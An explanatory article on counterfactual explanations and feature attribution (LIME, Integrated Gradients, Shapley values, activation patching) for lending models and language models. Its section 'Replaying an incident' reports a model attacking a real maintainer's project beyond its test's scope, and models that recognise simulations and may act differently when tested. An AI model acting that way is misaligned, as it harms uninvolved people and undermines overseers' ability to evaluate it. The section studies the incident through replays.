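Gender is 1 for men and 0 for women, race is 0 for African Americans, and the departments are family practice (0), intensive care (1), psychiatry (2) and emergency (3). James, one of the generated nurses, is an African American man in psychiatry. If his noise is 0.7, the equation gives 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.6, which rounds to 2. For a woman with the same noise, it gives 1.1, which rounds to 1, so James's female counterfactual works in intensive care. GPT-4o also left out the name when it rewrote the interview, although no equation includes names. If the model's prediction changes, the cause could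 be the gender, the department or the missing name.

"The effect of gender on this prediction" can therefore mean the effect of gender together with everything that follows from it, which the benchmark computes, or the effect of changing gender while holding the rest fixed, as in the lender's example. An employer who wants to know whether a model treats the same résumé differently under a woman's name needs the second, which hiring audits usually test. In the CV data, gender affects the label only through other concepts, such as education and work experience. GPT-4o's score of 0.21 for gender could come entirely from its responses to those concepts.

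Bjøru and colleagues divide an explanation of this kind into three parts: a causal model of the concepts, a mapping that turns the concepts into an input, and the model under study. Running the model again shows exactly how it responds to an input, but the analyst has to assume the other two parts or learn them from data. When the equations are only partly known, their method returns a range instead of a single figure, much like the limits on the share of patients who benefit from a drug. Toker and colleagues can ignore this problem because they wrote the equations and do not claim that the equations match the labor market, but someone who wants the first kind of effect for a real applicant has to address it.

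### When the same input gives different answers

Language models usually choose each word at random, in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, whether candidate A, a 54-year-old man, or candidate B, a 26-year-old woman, was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 runs, the model chose A 26% of the time. When the researchers swapped the two genders and changed nothing else, it chose A 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

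The effect on this one question is no longer a difference between two outputs. It is a shift between two distributions, and Matton and colleagues measure it by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the distributions are the same. For the swap it comes to

0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74) ≈ 0.42

If a concept has several alternative values, the measure averages over all of them. It gives the size of a shift but not its direction, so one has to look at the percentages to see that the model favors women.

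Running the model many times per question is expensive and slow, so the researchers use fewer runs and compensate by assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size across a dataset. The estimate for one question then depends partly on the answers to other questions, so it is partly an average, even though it looks like a figure for a single case.

Suppose a recruiter ran the first prompt once and got B. We can't tell from the percentages whether the model would have chosen A on that run if the genders had been swapped, for the same reason that a drug trial can't show which patients the drug saved. At least 0.70 − 0.26 = 0.44 of all runs must switch from B to A, and at most 0.70 can. Since the model chose B in 0.74 of the runs, between 59% and 95% of those would switch.

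Finding out how a different prompt would have changed a single answer also requires holding the randomness fixed. One way to sample is to take the logarithm of each option's probability, add to each a random number from the bell-like Gumbel distribution, and pick the option with the highest total. This gives every option exactly its intended probability. A Gumbel counterfactual keeps the random numbers from the original run, changes the prompt and picks again. Toker and colleagues mention such methods, including one that Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2025, as an alternative to switching off the randomness.

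Say the recruiter's run drew 0.5 for A and 1.0 for B:

| | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | −1.35 + 0.5 = −0.85 | −0.30 + 1.0 = 0.70 | B |
| Genders swapped | −0.36 + 0.5 = 0.14 | −1.20 + 1.0 = −0.20 | A |

So in this run, swapping the genders would have changed the answer. Under this rule, 59% of the runs that chose B would switch, which is the lowest share consistent with the percentages.

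But the answer depends on the rule. Another sampler could draw one number between 0 and 1 and choose A for the first prompt if the number is below 0.26, and for the second if it is above 0.30. This gives the same percentages as the Gumbel rule, but 95% of the runs that chose B for the first prompt would switch to A for the second. No one can rule out such a sampler from the outputs alone, although nobody would build one on purpose. An operator who knows the code and saved the random numbers can answer the question for its own system. An outsider who has only the text must assume a rule and then work with random numbers that could have produced that text, which generally gives a probability rather than a definite answer.

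In longer texts, if the counterfactual version has one extra word near the beginning, every later random number is applied to a different part of the sentence. Whether this still counts as "the same randomness" is a matter of convention.

### Replaying an incident

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used reruns to investigate a real event. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. In its reasoning, the model had described the people it targeted as simulated, which raised the question of whether it would have stopped if it had known they were real.

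In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the point where the model was about to submit the code. They replaced the history of the run with a summary of the kind models routinely use in long tasks, and added facts to it suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet.

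Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 attacked in every sample. With only about four edits, it usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. In the replays, an explicit prohibition greatly reduced attacks, while the facts about the victim made no measurable difference. This is strong evidence against the idea that the model attacked only because it thought the maintainer was fictional.

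Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in only 9 of 43 runs, so the behavior in the July run was not inevitable from the start. But the replays begin late in one of those nine runs, and from that point randomness matters less than it did for the recruiter. If every continuation with the changed facts ends in an attack, the random numbers drawn in the original run make little difference. For the prohibition, we can say at most that the run would probably have stopped.

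The replays also changed more than the facts, because a summary replaced the full history and a simulator replaced the real tools. A model that notices this may behave differently. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognized the simulation too often. They suspect that Claude Opus 5.5, which never attacked, may have held back partly because it realized it might be in a test.

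### Changing a value inside the network

Researchers can also rerun a model with a changed internal value instead of a changed input. In activation patching, also called causal tracing, they run the model on two prompts that differ in some detail and save the internal values, or activations, from the second run. Then they run the first prompt again, replacing one component's activation with the saved one. Any change in the output is the effect of that replacement on that prompt. If the model's output isn't sampled, this effect is as exact as the lender's 0.

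Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, give the prompt "The technician told the customer that she", with "he" in the second version. The continuation "could pay with cash" makes the customer a woman, and "had completed the repair" makes the technician one. Their measure of gender bias uses the ratio R between the probability of the second continuation and that of the first:

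ℓ = (R with the patch / R without it) − 1

If patching a component raises the ratio from 0.5 to 0.6, then ℓ = 0.2, and the component contributes to the stereotype on this prompt. The average effect over M prompts is (1/M) × Σ ℓᵢ. A component with ℓ = 0.2 on half of the prompts and −0.2 on the other half would average zero, even though it affects every prompt.

Testing components one by one can also mislead. Yan and colleagues found that in GPT2-small, an early language model, patching two attention heads (components that pass information between words) together can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. The same happens in the lender's model, where the applicant gets the loan only if both of her smaller flags are removed together.

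There are too many combinations of attention heads to test them all. DistilGPT2, an even smaller model, has 72 heads, which form more than 500 billion different sets of ten. Yan's group therefore uses an algorithm to search for the set with the largest mean effect over a whole dataset. Because this effect is an average, a different set may matter more on any single prompt.

Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, each cover a single prompt. The method replaces parts of the network with a substitute whose features are easier to interpret. It then freezes the attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on the others, at their values for that prompt. With the patterns frozen, the features' direct contributions to one another and to the output add up, and the graph displays them. A new prompt has different attention patterns and needs a new graph.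 Because the graph describes the substitute, researchers still have to change the corresponding activations in the original network and run it again to check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

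## How does a feature attribution explain one prediction?

If we rerun the lender's model without the high-debt flag, the result is still a denial. A feature attribution combines many comparisons of this kind into one number per feature. Four common methods are the gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values (often called SHAP). They make different comparisons, so they can produce different numbers for the same applicant.

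### Small changes and large ones

The gradient of a model f consists of the slopes of its output with respect to each feature, written ∂f/∂xᵢ. Each slope measures how fast the output changes when feature i changes slightly and the other features stay the same. For a neural network, the gradient takes little computation because one backward pass yields the slopes for all features.

Slopes make little sense for yes-or-no flags, but they can be computed for a function such as f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which Sarpong and Commey use as an example. Suppose x is a person's debt divided by her yearly income, and f(x) is her predicted risk of default. If she owes a full year's income, the risk is 0.993 and the slope is 5e^(−5), or about 0.034, so a slope-based attribution for debt is very low. That is correct for small changes, because the curve is nearly flat at this point, but eliminating her debt would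 lower her predicted risk to 0.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes larger changes. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed explaining a prediction by fitting a simple model g to the complicated model's behavior near one instance x:

1. Divide the instance into parts that a person can understand, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
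2. Remove random sets of parts and run the model on each altered version z.
3. Give each version a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance.
4. Fit a linear model g(z′) = w₀ + Σ wᵢz′ᵢ, where z′ᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if not, by minimizing Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z′))². For readability, g may use only a few parts. The coefficients wᵢ are the attributions.

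The lender's model has only eight combinations of flags, so an analyst can test them all. If each missing flag halves a combination's weight, the default flag gets an attribution of 0.89 and the two smaller flags get 0.22 each. If all eight combinations count equally, the attributions are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25. Both fits are correct, and they differ only in how the analyst defines "near".

The first fit also predicts a denial probability of −0.30 for an applicant with no flags, which is impossible. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses two ways to avoid such values. One is to fit the logit (the logarithm of the odds), which can be any number, but the coefficients then describe changes in the logit, not the probability. The other is to bend the line so it stays between 0 and 1, but then a coefficient no longer stands for a fixed change in the output.

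LIME can still be useful without exact figures, because it can expose faults that a classifier's accuracy doesn't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. For one post, the words with the most weight included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

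LIME could reveal the fault because it lay in single words. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a version of LIME that only removes patches of an image could not explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", since the tone is in every patch.

### Attributions that add up

LIME's coefficients for the applicant sum to 1.33 in the first fit and 1.25 in the second, although removing all three flags changes the output only from 1 to 0. Many researchers therefore require an attribution method to satisfy *completeness*. The attributions φᵢ must add up to the difference between the output for the instance x and the output for the baseline x′:

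φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that completeness gives meaning to an attribution's size and sign. A feature with an attribution of 0.2 then contributes 0.2 to the change in the output.

A second requirement, *linearity*, concerns models that combine other models. If a lender computes a weighted sum of two scores, the attributions for the sum must be the same weighted sum of the attributions for each score:

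φᵢ(a·f₁ + b·f₂) = a·φᵢ(f₁) + b·φᵢ(f₂)

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of several models that vote. Linearity lets an analyst explain each model separately and combine the results to explain the combined score. If the lender then compares that score with a threshold to make a decision, the analyst has to calculate new attributions for the decision.

Two other common axioms are the dummy axiom, which requires an attribution of 0 for a feature that never affects the output, and the symmetry axiom, which requires equal attributions for features that play identical roles.

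Integrated Gradients satisfies all four. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it as

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The analyst picks a baseline, such as a black image, and a program moves from it to the instance in a straight line, taking 20 to 300 steps. At each step, the program computes the gradient, which contains the slope of the model's output for each feature. It then averages each feature's slopes and multiplies the average by the feature's total change. In the debt example, the slope falls from 5 at no debt to 0.034 at a year's income of debt, and its average is 0.993. Multiplying that average by the change in debt now attributes the whole difference in risk to debt.

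The lender's decision has no slopes, but the analyst can replace the sharp threshold with a very steep smooth curve. All along the path from no flags to three flags, each flag's slope is then proportional to its points, so the default gets 4/6 and the other two flags get 1/6 each.

### The six orders

Shapley values give the same fractions through a different calculation. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. An analyst applies them to a model by starting from the baseline, switching the features to the applicant's values one at a time, and crediting each feature with the change it produces in the model's output. The credit depends on the order of the switches, so a feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

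With three flags there are six orders. The applicant's score starts at 0, and the denial comes when it reaches 5.

| Order | Score after each step | Flag that triggers the denial |
|---|---|---|
| Default, high debt, short history | 4, 5, 6 | High debt |
| Default, short history, high debt | 4, 5, 6 | Short history |
| High debt, default, short history | 1, 5, 6 | Default |
| High debt, short history, default | 1, 2, 6 | Default |
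| Short history, default, high debt | 1, 5, 6 | Default |
| Short history, high debt, default | 1, 2, 6 | Default |

The default triggers the denial in four of the six orders, and each of the other two flags does so in one. Their attributions are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

For n features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes feature i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S have the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives both descriptions.

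The Shapley values match Integrated Gradients here by coincidence. If a default counted for 4.5 points, the lender would still make the same decision about every possible applicant, so the Shapley values would not change. But Integrated Gradients would give the default 4.5/6.5, or 0.69, because it also uses the model's response to inputs such as four-fifths of a default.

A larger disagreement comes from an example by Sundararajan and colleagues, f = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Suppose a bank lends the smaller of two amounts, x₁ based on income and x₂ based on collateral. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole loan to income, because income sets the limit at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values attribute half the loan to each feature, because the bank lends nothing if either amount is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues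 call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one of these answers.

Shapley values became popular in explainable AI after *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) values. The paper also showed that several existing methods, including LIME, share the same additive form. For a given v, only the Shapley values satisfy completeness, linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom together.

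Computing Shapley values exactly requires v for all 2ⁿ sets of features, which is more than a million sets for 20 features. KernelSHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's methods, samples some of the sets and fits a linear model as LIME does, but it weights the sets so that the fit yields the Shapley values if the sample includes every set. For the applicant, KernelSHAP gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, where LIME gave 0.89, 0.22 and 0.22. TreeSHAP, a later method, computes exact values quickly for models made of decision trees.

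### A different baseline

So far the comparison has been with an applicant who has no flags. Suppose instead that the lender compares her with its whole pool, in which 20% have a default, half have high debt and half have a short history, all independently. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the Shapley values against a population are the averages of the values against each of its members. The calculation therefore needs only four kinds of comparison applicant:

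| Comparison applicant | Share of pool | Default | High debt | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 20% | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| No default, one or both other flags | 60% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Default only | 5% | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Default and one or both other flags | 15% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the pool | 100% | 0.733 | 0.058 | 0.058 |

The last group contributes nothing, since the lender denies those applicants too and there is no difference to divide.

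The three averages sum to 0.85, which is 1 for her denial minus the pool's denial rate of 0.15. The lender's model and the applicant are the same as before, but the averages divide the difference between her and a typical applicant instead of someone with a spotless file. Applicants in the pool often have high debt or a short history too, so those two flags do little to set her apart, and their shares each fall from 0.167 to 0.058.

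Programmers often use a baseline in which every feature is zero, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that this can produce odd results because the meaning of zero may be arbitrary. For example, if a hospital's database codes women as 0 and men as 1, sex always gets an attribution of 0 for women but may get a nonzero attribution for men. Swapping the codes reverses this without changing any prediction.

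### Three ways to fill in what is missing

The flags in the pool were independent, which real features rarely are. Before computing v(S), an analyst then has to decide how the features outside S should vary. There are three main options, where X stands for a randomly drawn person:

- Marginal Shapley values draw the missing features without regard to the known ones: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
- Conditional Shapley values draw them from people who share the known features: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].
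- Causal Shapley values draw them as they would be if someone had set the known features to their values: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

Suppose a simpler lender denies everyone with high debt and ignores everything else. Half of its applicants recently lost a job. Of these, 80% have high debt, compared with 20% of the others, so the overall denial rate is 0.50. The lender denies an applicant who lost her job and has high debt. If a denial counts as 1, the attributions have to divide the 0.50 difference between her result and the overall rate.

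| Method | Job loss | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0.50 |
| Conditional | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Causal, if job loss leads to debt | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Causal, if illness leads to both | 0 | 0.50 |

In the conditional calculation, learning about the job loss first raises the expected denial rate from 0.50 to 0.80, and then learning about the debt adds 0.20. In the other order, the debt adds the full 0.50 and the job loss adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.15 for job loss and 0.35 for debt. The causal calculation gives the same result if job loss leads to debt. But if illness causes both, making someone lose her job would not put her in debt, so job loss gets an attribution of zero.

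This example follows the structure of one in *Causal Shapley Values* by Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020). They point out that marginal values can reflect only a feature's direct effect on the model, whereas causal values also include its effect through other features. Their example is a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., which predicted about 6,100 rentals for a day in October 2012 and about 6,200 for a day in December, both at roughly 13 degrees Celsius. Marginal values explained the two predictions in much the same way, mostly by temperature. Causal values also gave credit to the season, so they could reflect that 13 degrees is cool for October but warm for December.

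The method of Heskes and colleagues lets the analyst supply a partial order, such as "season comes before weather", instead of a full causal model. The analyst also says whether features at the same level share a hidden cause or affect one another. The table shows how much the attributions depend on getting this information right, since the same data fit both causal rows.

The terminology is inconsistent. The SHAP literature often calls marginal values "interventional" because the analyst intervenes on the model's input. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses the same word for filling in features according to a causal structure. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values as conditional values, but KernelSHAP computes marginal ones by default.

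### True to the model or true to the data?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend marginal values because the numbers entered into an algorithm don't causally affect each other, even when the real features do. Marginal values are "true to the model", meaning they never credit a feature that the model ignores. *Shapley Explanations*, a review of these methods, describes a hypothetical moving company whose hiring model uses only the applicant's gender. Because gender correlates with lifting capacity, conditional values credit both, which makes the model look less biased than it is.

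One argument for being "true to the data" is that marginal values draw features independently, which can produce a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history, and the model's output for such a person may be meaningless. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) also cites an argument that only the conditional approach is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. An unused feature also sometimes deserves credit. A mortgage model that leaves out race but uses zip codes may still depend on race indirectly, and conditional values can reveal this.

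Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the application, and test each approach where they expect it to do well. In the first test, they trained a model to predict defaults on LendingClub loans. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution and set them to their averages one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking.

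This result was close to guaranteed because the model was linear on the log-odds scale. In such a model, the marginal value of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the coefficient and μᵢ is the feature's average. Setting the feature to its average changes the log-odds by exactly this amount. The test confirms that marginal values describe the model, but it is not independent evidence that they are better explanations.

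The second test used gene activity in leukemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, trained a model to predict it, and ranked the genes by their average attribution. Conditional values found more of the 40 than marginal values did. This type of model tends to use only one gene from a correlated group, and conditional values spread the credit over the group. Marginal values worked about as well with a different type of model that spreads the credit itself. That approach took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. For scientific discovery, choosing a better model can therefore make it less important whether the values are conditional or marginal.

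*Shapley Explanations* suggests choosing between marginal, conditional and causal values according to the question a loan applicant asks. If she asks "What if I resubmit my application and say my income is X?", she is asking about the model, and marginal values suit the question. If she asks "What if I increase my income to X?", she needs causal values, because her savings may grow along with her income. Conditional values suit neither question, because they describe how much each fact would change the prediction expected by someone who did not yet know the other facts. Even causal values explain only the model's prediction, not whether she would repay.

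Researchers have not settled on whether to use conditional or marginal Shapley values by default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls conditional values standard, while Sarpong and Commey recommend marginal ones for models made of decision trees. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) computes both for prediction tasks based on US census data.

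### When the division is a valid answer

The three methods of filling in features agree when the features are independent. If the model is also additive, meaning it sums a separate contribution from each feature, the order doesn't matter either. The original lender's points are an example. Compared with an applicant with no flags, the applicant's score of 6 divides into 4, 1 and 1. Compared with the pool, whose average score is 1.8, the 4.2 points above that average divide into 3.2, 0.5 and 0.5. A default adds 4 points whatever else is in the file, so its attribution compared with an applicant with no flags equals the effect of removing that flag alone.

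Each smaller flag matters only in combination with the default, so the lender's decision is not additive. The fractions 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 still validly divide the difference between a denial and an approval, if one accepts the rule that all orders of adding the flags count equally, but they are not the effects of removing each flag.

Dividing a model's output among its features makes the most sense when the output is an amount. Sundararajan and colleagues say that completeness is desirable when a score is used as a number, as when an insurer sets premiums from people's credit features. A customer who pays a $600 surcharge can ask how much of it comes from an old default. A denied applicant can also be told that two-thirds of her denial comes from the default, but that fraction doesn't correspond to any part of the decision, because a denial can't be divided.

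Attribution scores mean little unless readers know the choices made in computing them. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. It includes the exact model output being explained, the definition of a feature, the baseline, the method for filling in absent features, and the number of samples.

### Features and outputs in a language model

Sarpong and Commey consider attribution for large language models largely an open problem. The lender's model has three obvious features and one output. A language model's prompt consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), which also form phrases and sentences, and its answer is a text that may differ on every run. An analyst must therefore first decide what to treat as a feature and which number to divide among the features.

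*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose both the features and the number to be explained. The features can be words, sentences or hand-picked phrases. The tool removes different combinations of them from the prompt, asks the model for ten answers to each altered prompt, and counts how many pass a yes-or-no test, such as containing the word "no". It then uses KernelSHAP to estimate Shapley values from these counts.

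In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini has to decide whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer. The restaurant serves only steak tartare, and the customer does not want to eat raw meat. The model correctly advises against it. When each feature is a whole sentence, the two sentences containing these facts get the highest attributions. The user then splits them into phrases, and "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish" contribute strongly. A score for how well the attributions predict the effect of removing text rises from 0.77 to 0.96.

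The attributions show that the answer depended on the right phrases. They don't establish Boyle and colleagues' conclusion that the model followed the correct reasoning, because a model that had merely learned to say no when "tartare" and "raw meat" appear together could produce a similar pattern. In a small user study, four experts preferred explanations with hand-picked phrases to those from two automatic methods in 64% of comparisons, but they were judging how helpful the explanations seemed.

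Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid repeated sampling by explaining the probability of one particular response. For a prompt p and a response r, the score of the token in position i is

Aᵢ = log [P(r | p) / P(r | p with token i unknown)]

If the response has a probability of 0.30 given the full prompt and 0.03 when the token is unknown, the score is log 10, or about 2.3. The method computes the second probability by trying every token in the model's vocabulary in that position and averaging the results, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token given the rest of the prompt. This is the conditional way of filling in a missing feature, but it uses the model's own predictions instead of data about people.

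The method requires the model's token probabilities, which chatbots usually do not provide. It also explains the exact wording of a response, so a rephrased answer with the same meaning counts as a different response. Boyle and colleagues' yes-or-no test can treat the two as the same.

Each score compares the full prompt only with a prompt that lacks one token, so the scores are not Shapley values and need not add up to any particular total. If a prompt says twice that the customer is vegetarian, the model can infer either mention from the other, so both may score close to 0 even though the answer depends on the fact.

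## When does a feature attribution mislead?

Readers cannot always infer from a positive attribution that raising the feature would raise the model's output, or from an attribution near zero that the feature makes no difference. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that neither inference is safe for flexible models such as neural networks if the attribution method satisfies completeness and linearity, as Shapley values and Integrated Gradients do. Linearity here means that when a model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own contribution. The mistake is common, and researchers make it too. The paper's example is a 2021 study of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and colleagues, which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on its measure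 of patient survival.

### Opposite models, same attribution

Suppose two lenders score applicants only by the length of their credit history. Lender A gives 1 point per year. Lender B gives 3 points for each of the first five years, then subtracts 1 point for each further year. An applicant with ten years of history scores 10 with both lenders, and the baseline of no history scores 0, so completeness requires an attribution of 10 in both cases. But another year of history would raise her score by 1 point at lender A and lower it by 1 point at lender B.

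An attribution can also be negative when increasing the feature would raise the score. Lender C scores everyone with at least eight years of history exactly as lender A does, but gives 20 points to people with none. The same applicant's attribution is now 10 − 20 = −10, although another year would still add a point. The attribution depends on how the model scores the baseline, which may be nothing like the applicant.

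Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result as a hypothesis test. An analyst wants to know which of two behaviors a model shows near an instance, such as whether its output rises or falls with a feature, and may use any rule that relies only on the attribution. The rule's *specificity* is its lowest probability of being right about any model with the first behavior, and its *sensitivity* is the same for the second behavior. The theorem says that

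specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A coin flip is right half the time under each behavior, while always answering "rises" is right every time under one and never under the other. Both sets of rates add up to 1, so in the worst case no rule beats guessing. The same limit applies when the two behaviors are "changes" and "does not change", so an attribution of zero does not show that a feature is irrelevant.

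The proof works much like the example of the lenders. One can leave a model alone near the instance and bend it elsewhere until the attribution takes any chosen value. This requires three assumptions:

- The feature can take more than a few values around the instance.
- The baseline includes some value outside the neighborhood that the analyst is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behavior of interest near the instance with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

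The theorem does not strictly cover the cancer study, because a trial either applies an eligibility criterion or does not. But such yes-or-no features can also get misleading attributions of zero.

An attribution can have the wrong sign even for a simple formula. Take f(x) = x² − x at x = 1, with two equally likely baseline values, √0.6 and −√0.6. The output at x = 1 is 0, and the outputs at the baselines are about −0.17 and 1.37, which average to 0.6. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal the whole difference, 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. But the slope at x = 1 is 2x − 1 = 1, so raising x slightly raises the output. At x = 1.1, for example, the output is 0.11.

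Bilodeau and colleagues show how common this error can be, using the formulas ax² − x with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For a range of baselines, the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. With the baseline used here, the sign is wrong for every a between 0.5 and 2.5, or about 30% of the time.

The theorem does not apply to linear models, because an analyst who knows how far a feature is from its baseline average can work out its coefficient from the attribution and predict the effect of any change. The theorem also does not rule out using attributions only to divide a score among features. At lenders A and B, the applicant does score 10 points more than someone with no credit history, but it would be a mistake to infer from those 10 points how an eleventh year of history would change the score. The gradient, which is +1 at lender A and −1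 at lender B, correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change.

### Tests on real networks

A worst-case theorem leaves open whether attributions work well enough on the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, five of them tables (including one of credit approvals) and three of them collections of images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and picked 20 test instances. For each instance, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the output. They then checked whether attributions could answer two questions:

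- **Recourse:** Is the output higher on average when the feature goes up than when it goes down?
- **Spurious features:** Does the output vary more with this feature than it does in 80% of comparable cases?

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of the experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was about as good as guessing.

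The recourse test is somewhat unfair to SHAP because it treats a high attribution as a sign that the feature should go up. Suppose a linear model gives 1 point per $1,000 of savings, and an applicant has $2,000 when the average is $5,000. Her attribution for savings is −3 because she has $3,000 less than average, even though saving more would raise her score. A careful user would take this into account. In a linear model, the problem disappears if the baseline is the lowest value of each feature, and Integrated Gradients generally did better with that baseline than with the average. The objection doesn't apply to the theorem, which covers every possible rule.

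The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to decide exactly what one wants to know and run the model many times. To find out whether a feature matters within a distance δ of its current value, an analyst can try n random values and see whether the output ever changes noticeably. This never raises a false alarm about a feature that has no effect. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and the analyst wants to detect changes of at least ε, the probability of catching a feature that matters is at least

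1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each run has a 40% chance of revealing the effect, so five runs reveal it 92% of the time. If several features may have to change together, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For the ten pixels of a watermark, the same 92% chance takes about 20,000 runs, which is feasible for a small model but takes a lot of compute for a large one.

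### Credit for irrelevant features

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) criticizes SHAP using examples small enough to check by hand. One example is a model with two yes-or-no features. If the first is "yes", the output is always 1. If the first is "no", the output is 1.5 when the second is "yes" and −0.5 when it is "no". The instance to explain has "yes" for both, so its output is 1.

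The first feature alone guarantees this output, and the second cannot change it while the first stays at "yes". But SHAP gives the first feature 0 and the second 0.25. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.75, and the calculation goes as follows:

| Order | Credit to the first feature | Credit to the second feature |
|---|---|---|
| First, then second | From 0.75 to 1: +0.25 | From 1 to 1: 0 |
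| Second, then first | From 1.25 to 1: −0.25 | From 0.75 to 1.25: +0.50 |
| Average | 0 | 0.25 |

The first feature's attribution is zero because its two effects cancel out when averaged. Létoffé and colleagues give similar examples for classifiers and for models whose output varies continuously. In one classifier with three features, the only relevant feature gets an attribution of 0 and an irrelevant one gets −0.5.

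These scores are correct Shapley values, so whether they are flaws depends on what the reader takes a zero to mean. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separates several kinds of irrelevance. A feature may never affect the model's output, carry no information about the outcome, fail to improve predictions, or have no causal effect in the world. One kind does not generally imply another. For example, if an outcome occurs when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, neither coin alone gives any information about the outcome, but the two together determine it.

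As a remedy, Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but changing v(S), the value of a set of features S. Instead of the average output, v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In their example, the first feature then gets a score of 1 and the second gets 0. For the original lender's applicant, the corrected scores are 2/3 for the default and 1/6 for each smaller flag, the same as her Shapley values when she is compared with someone who has no flags. The scores match because a combination of her flags guarantees a denial exactly when it would lead to a denial on its own.

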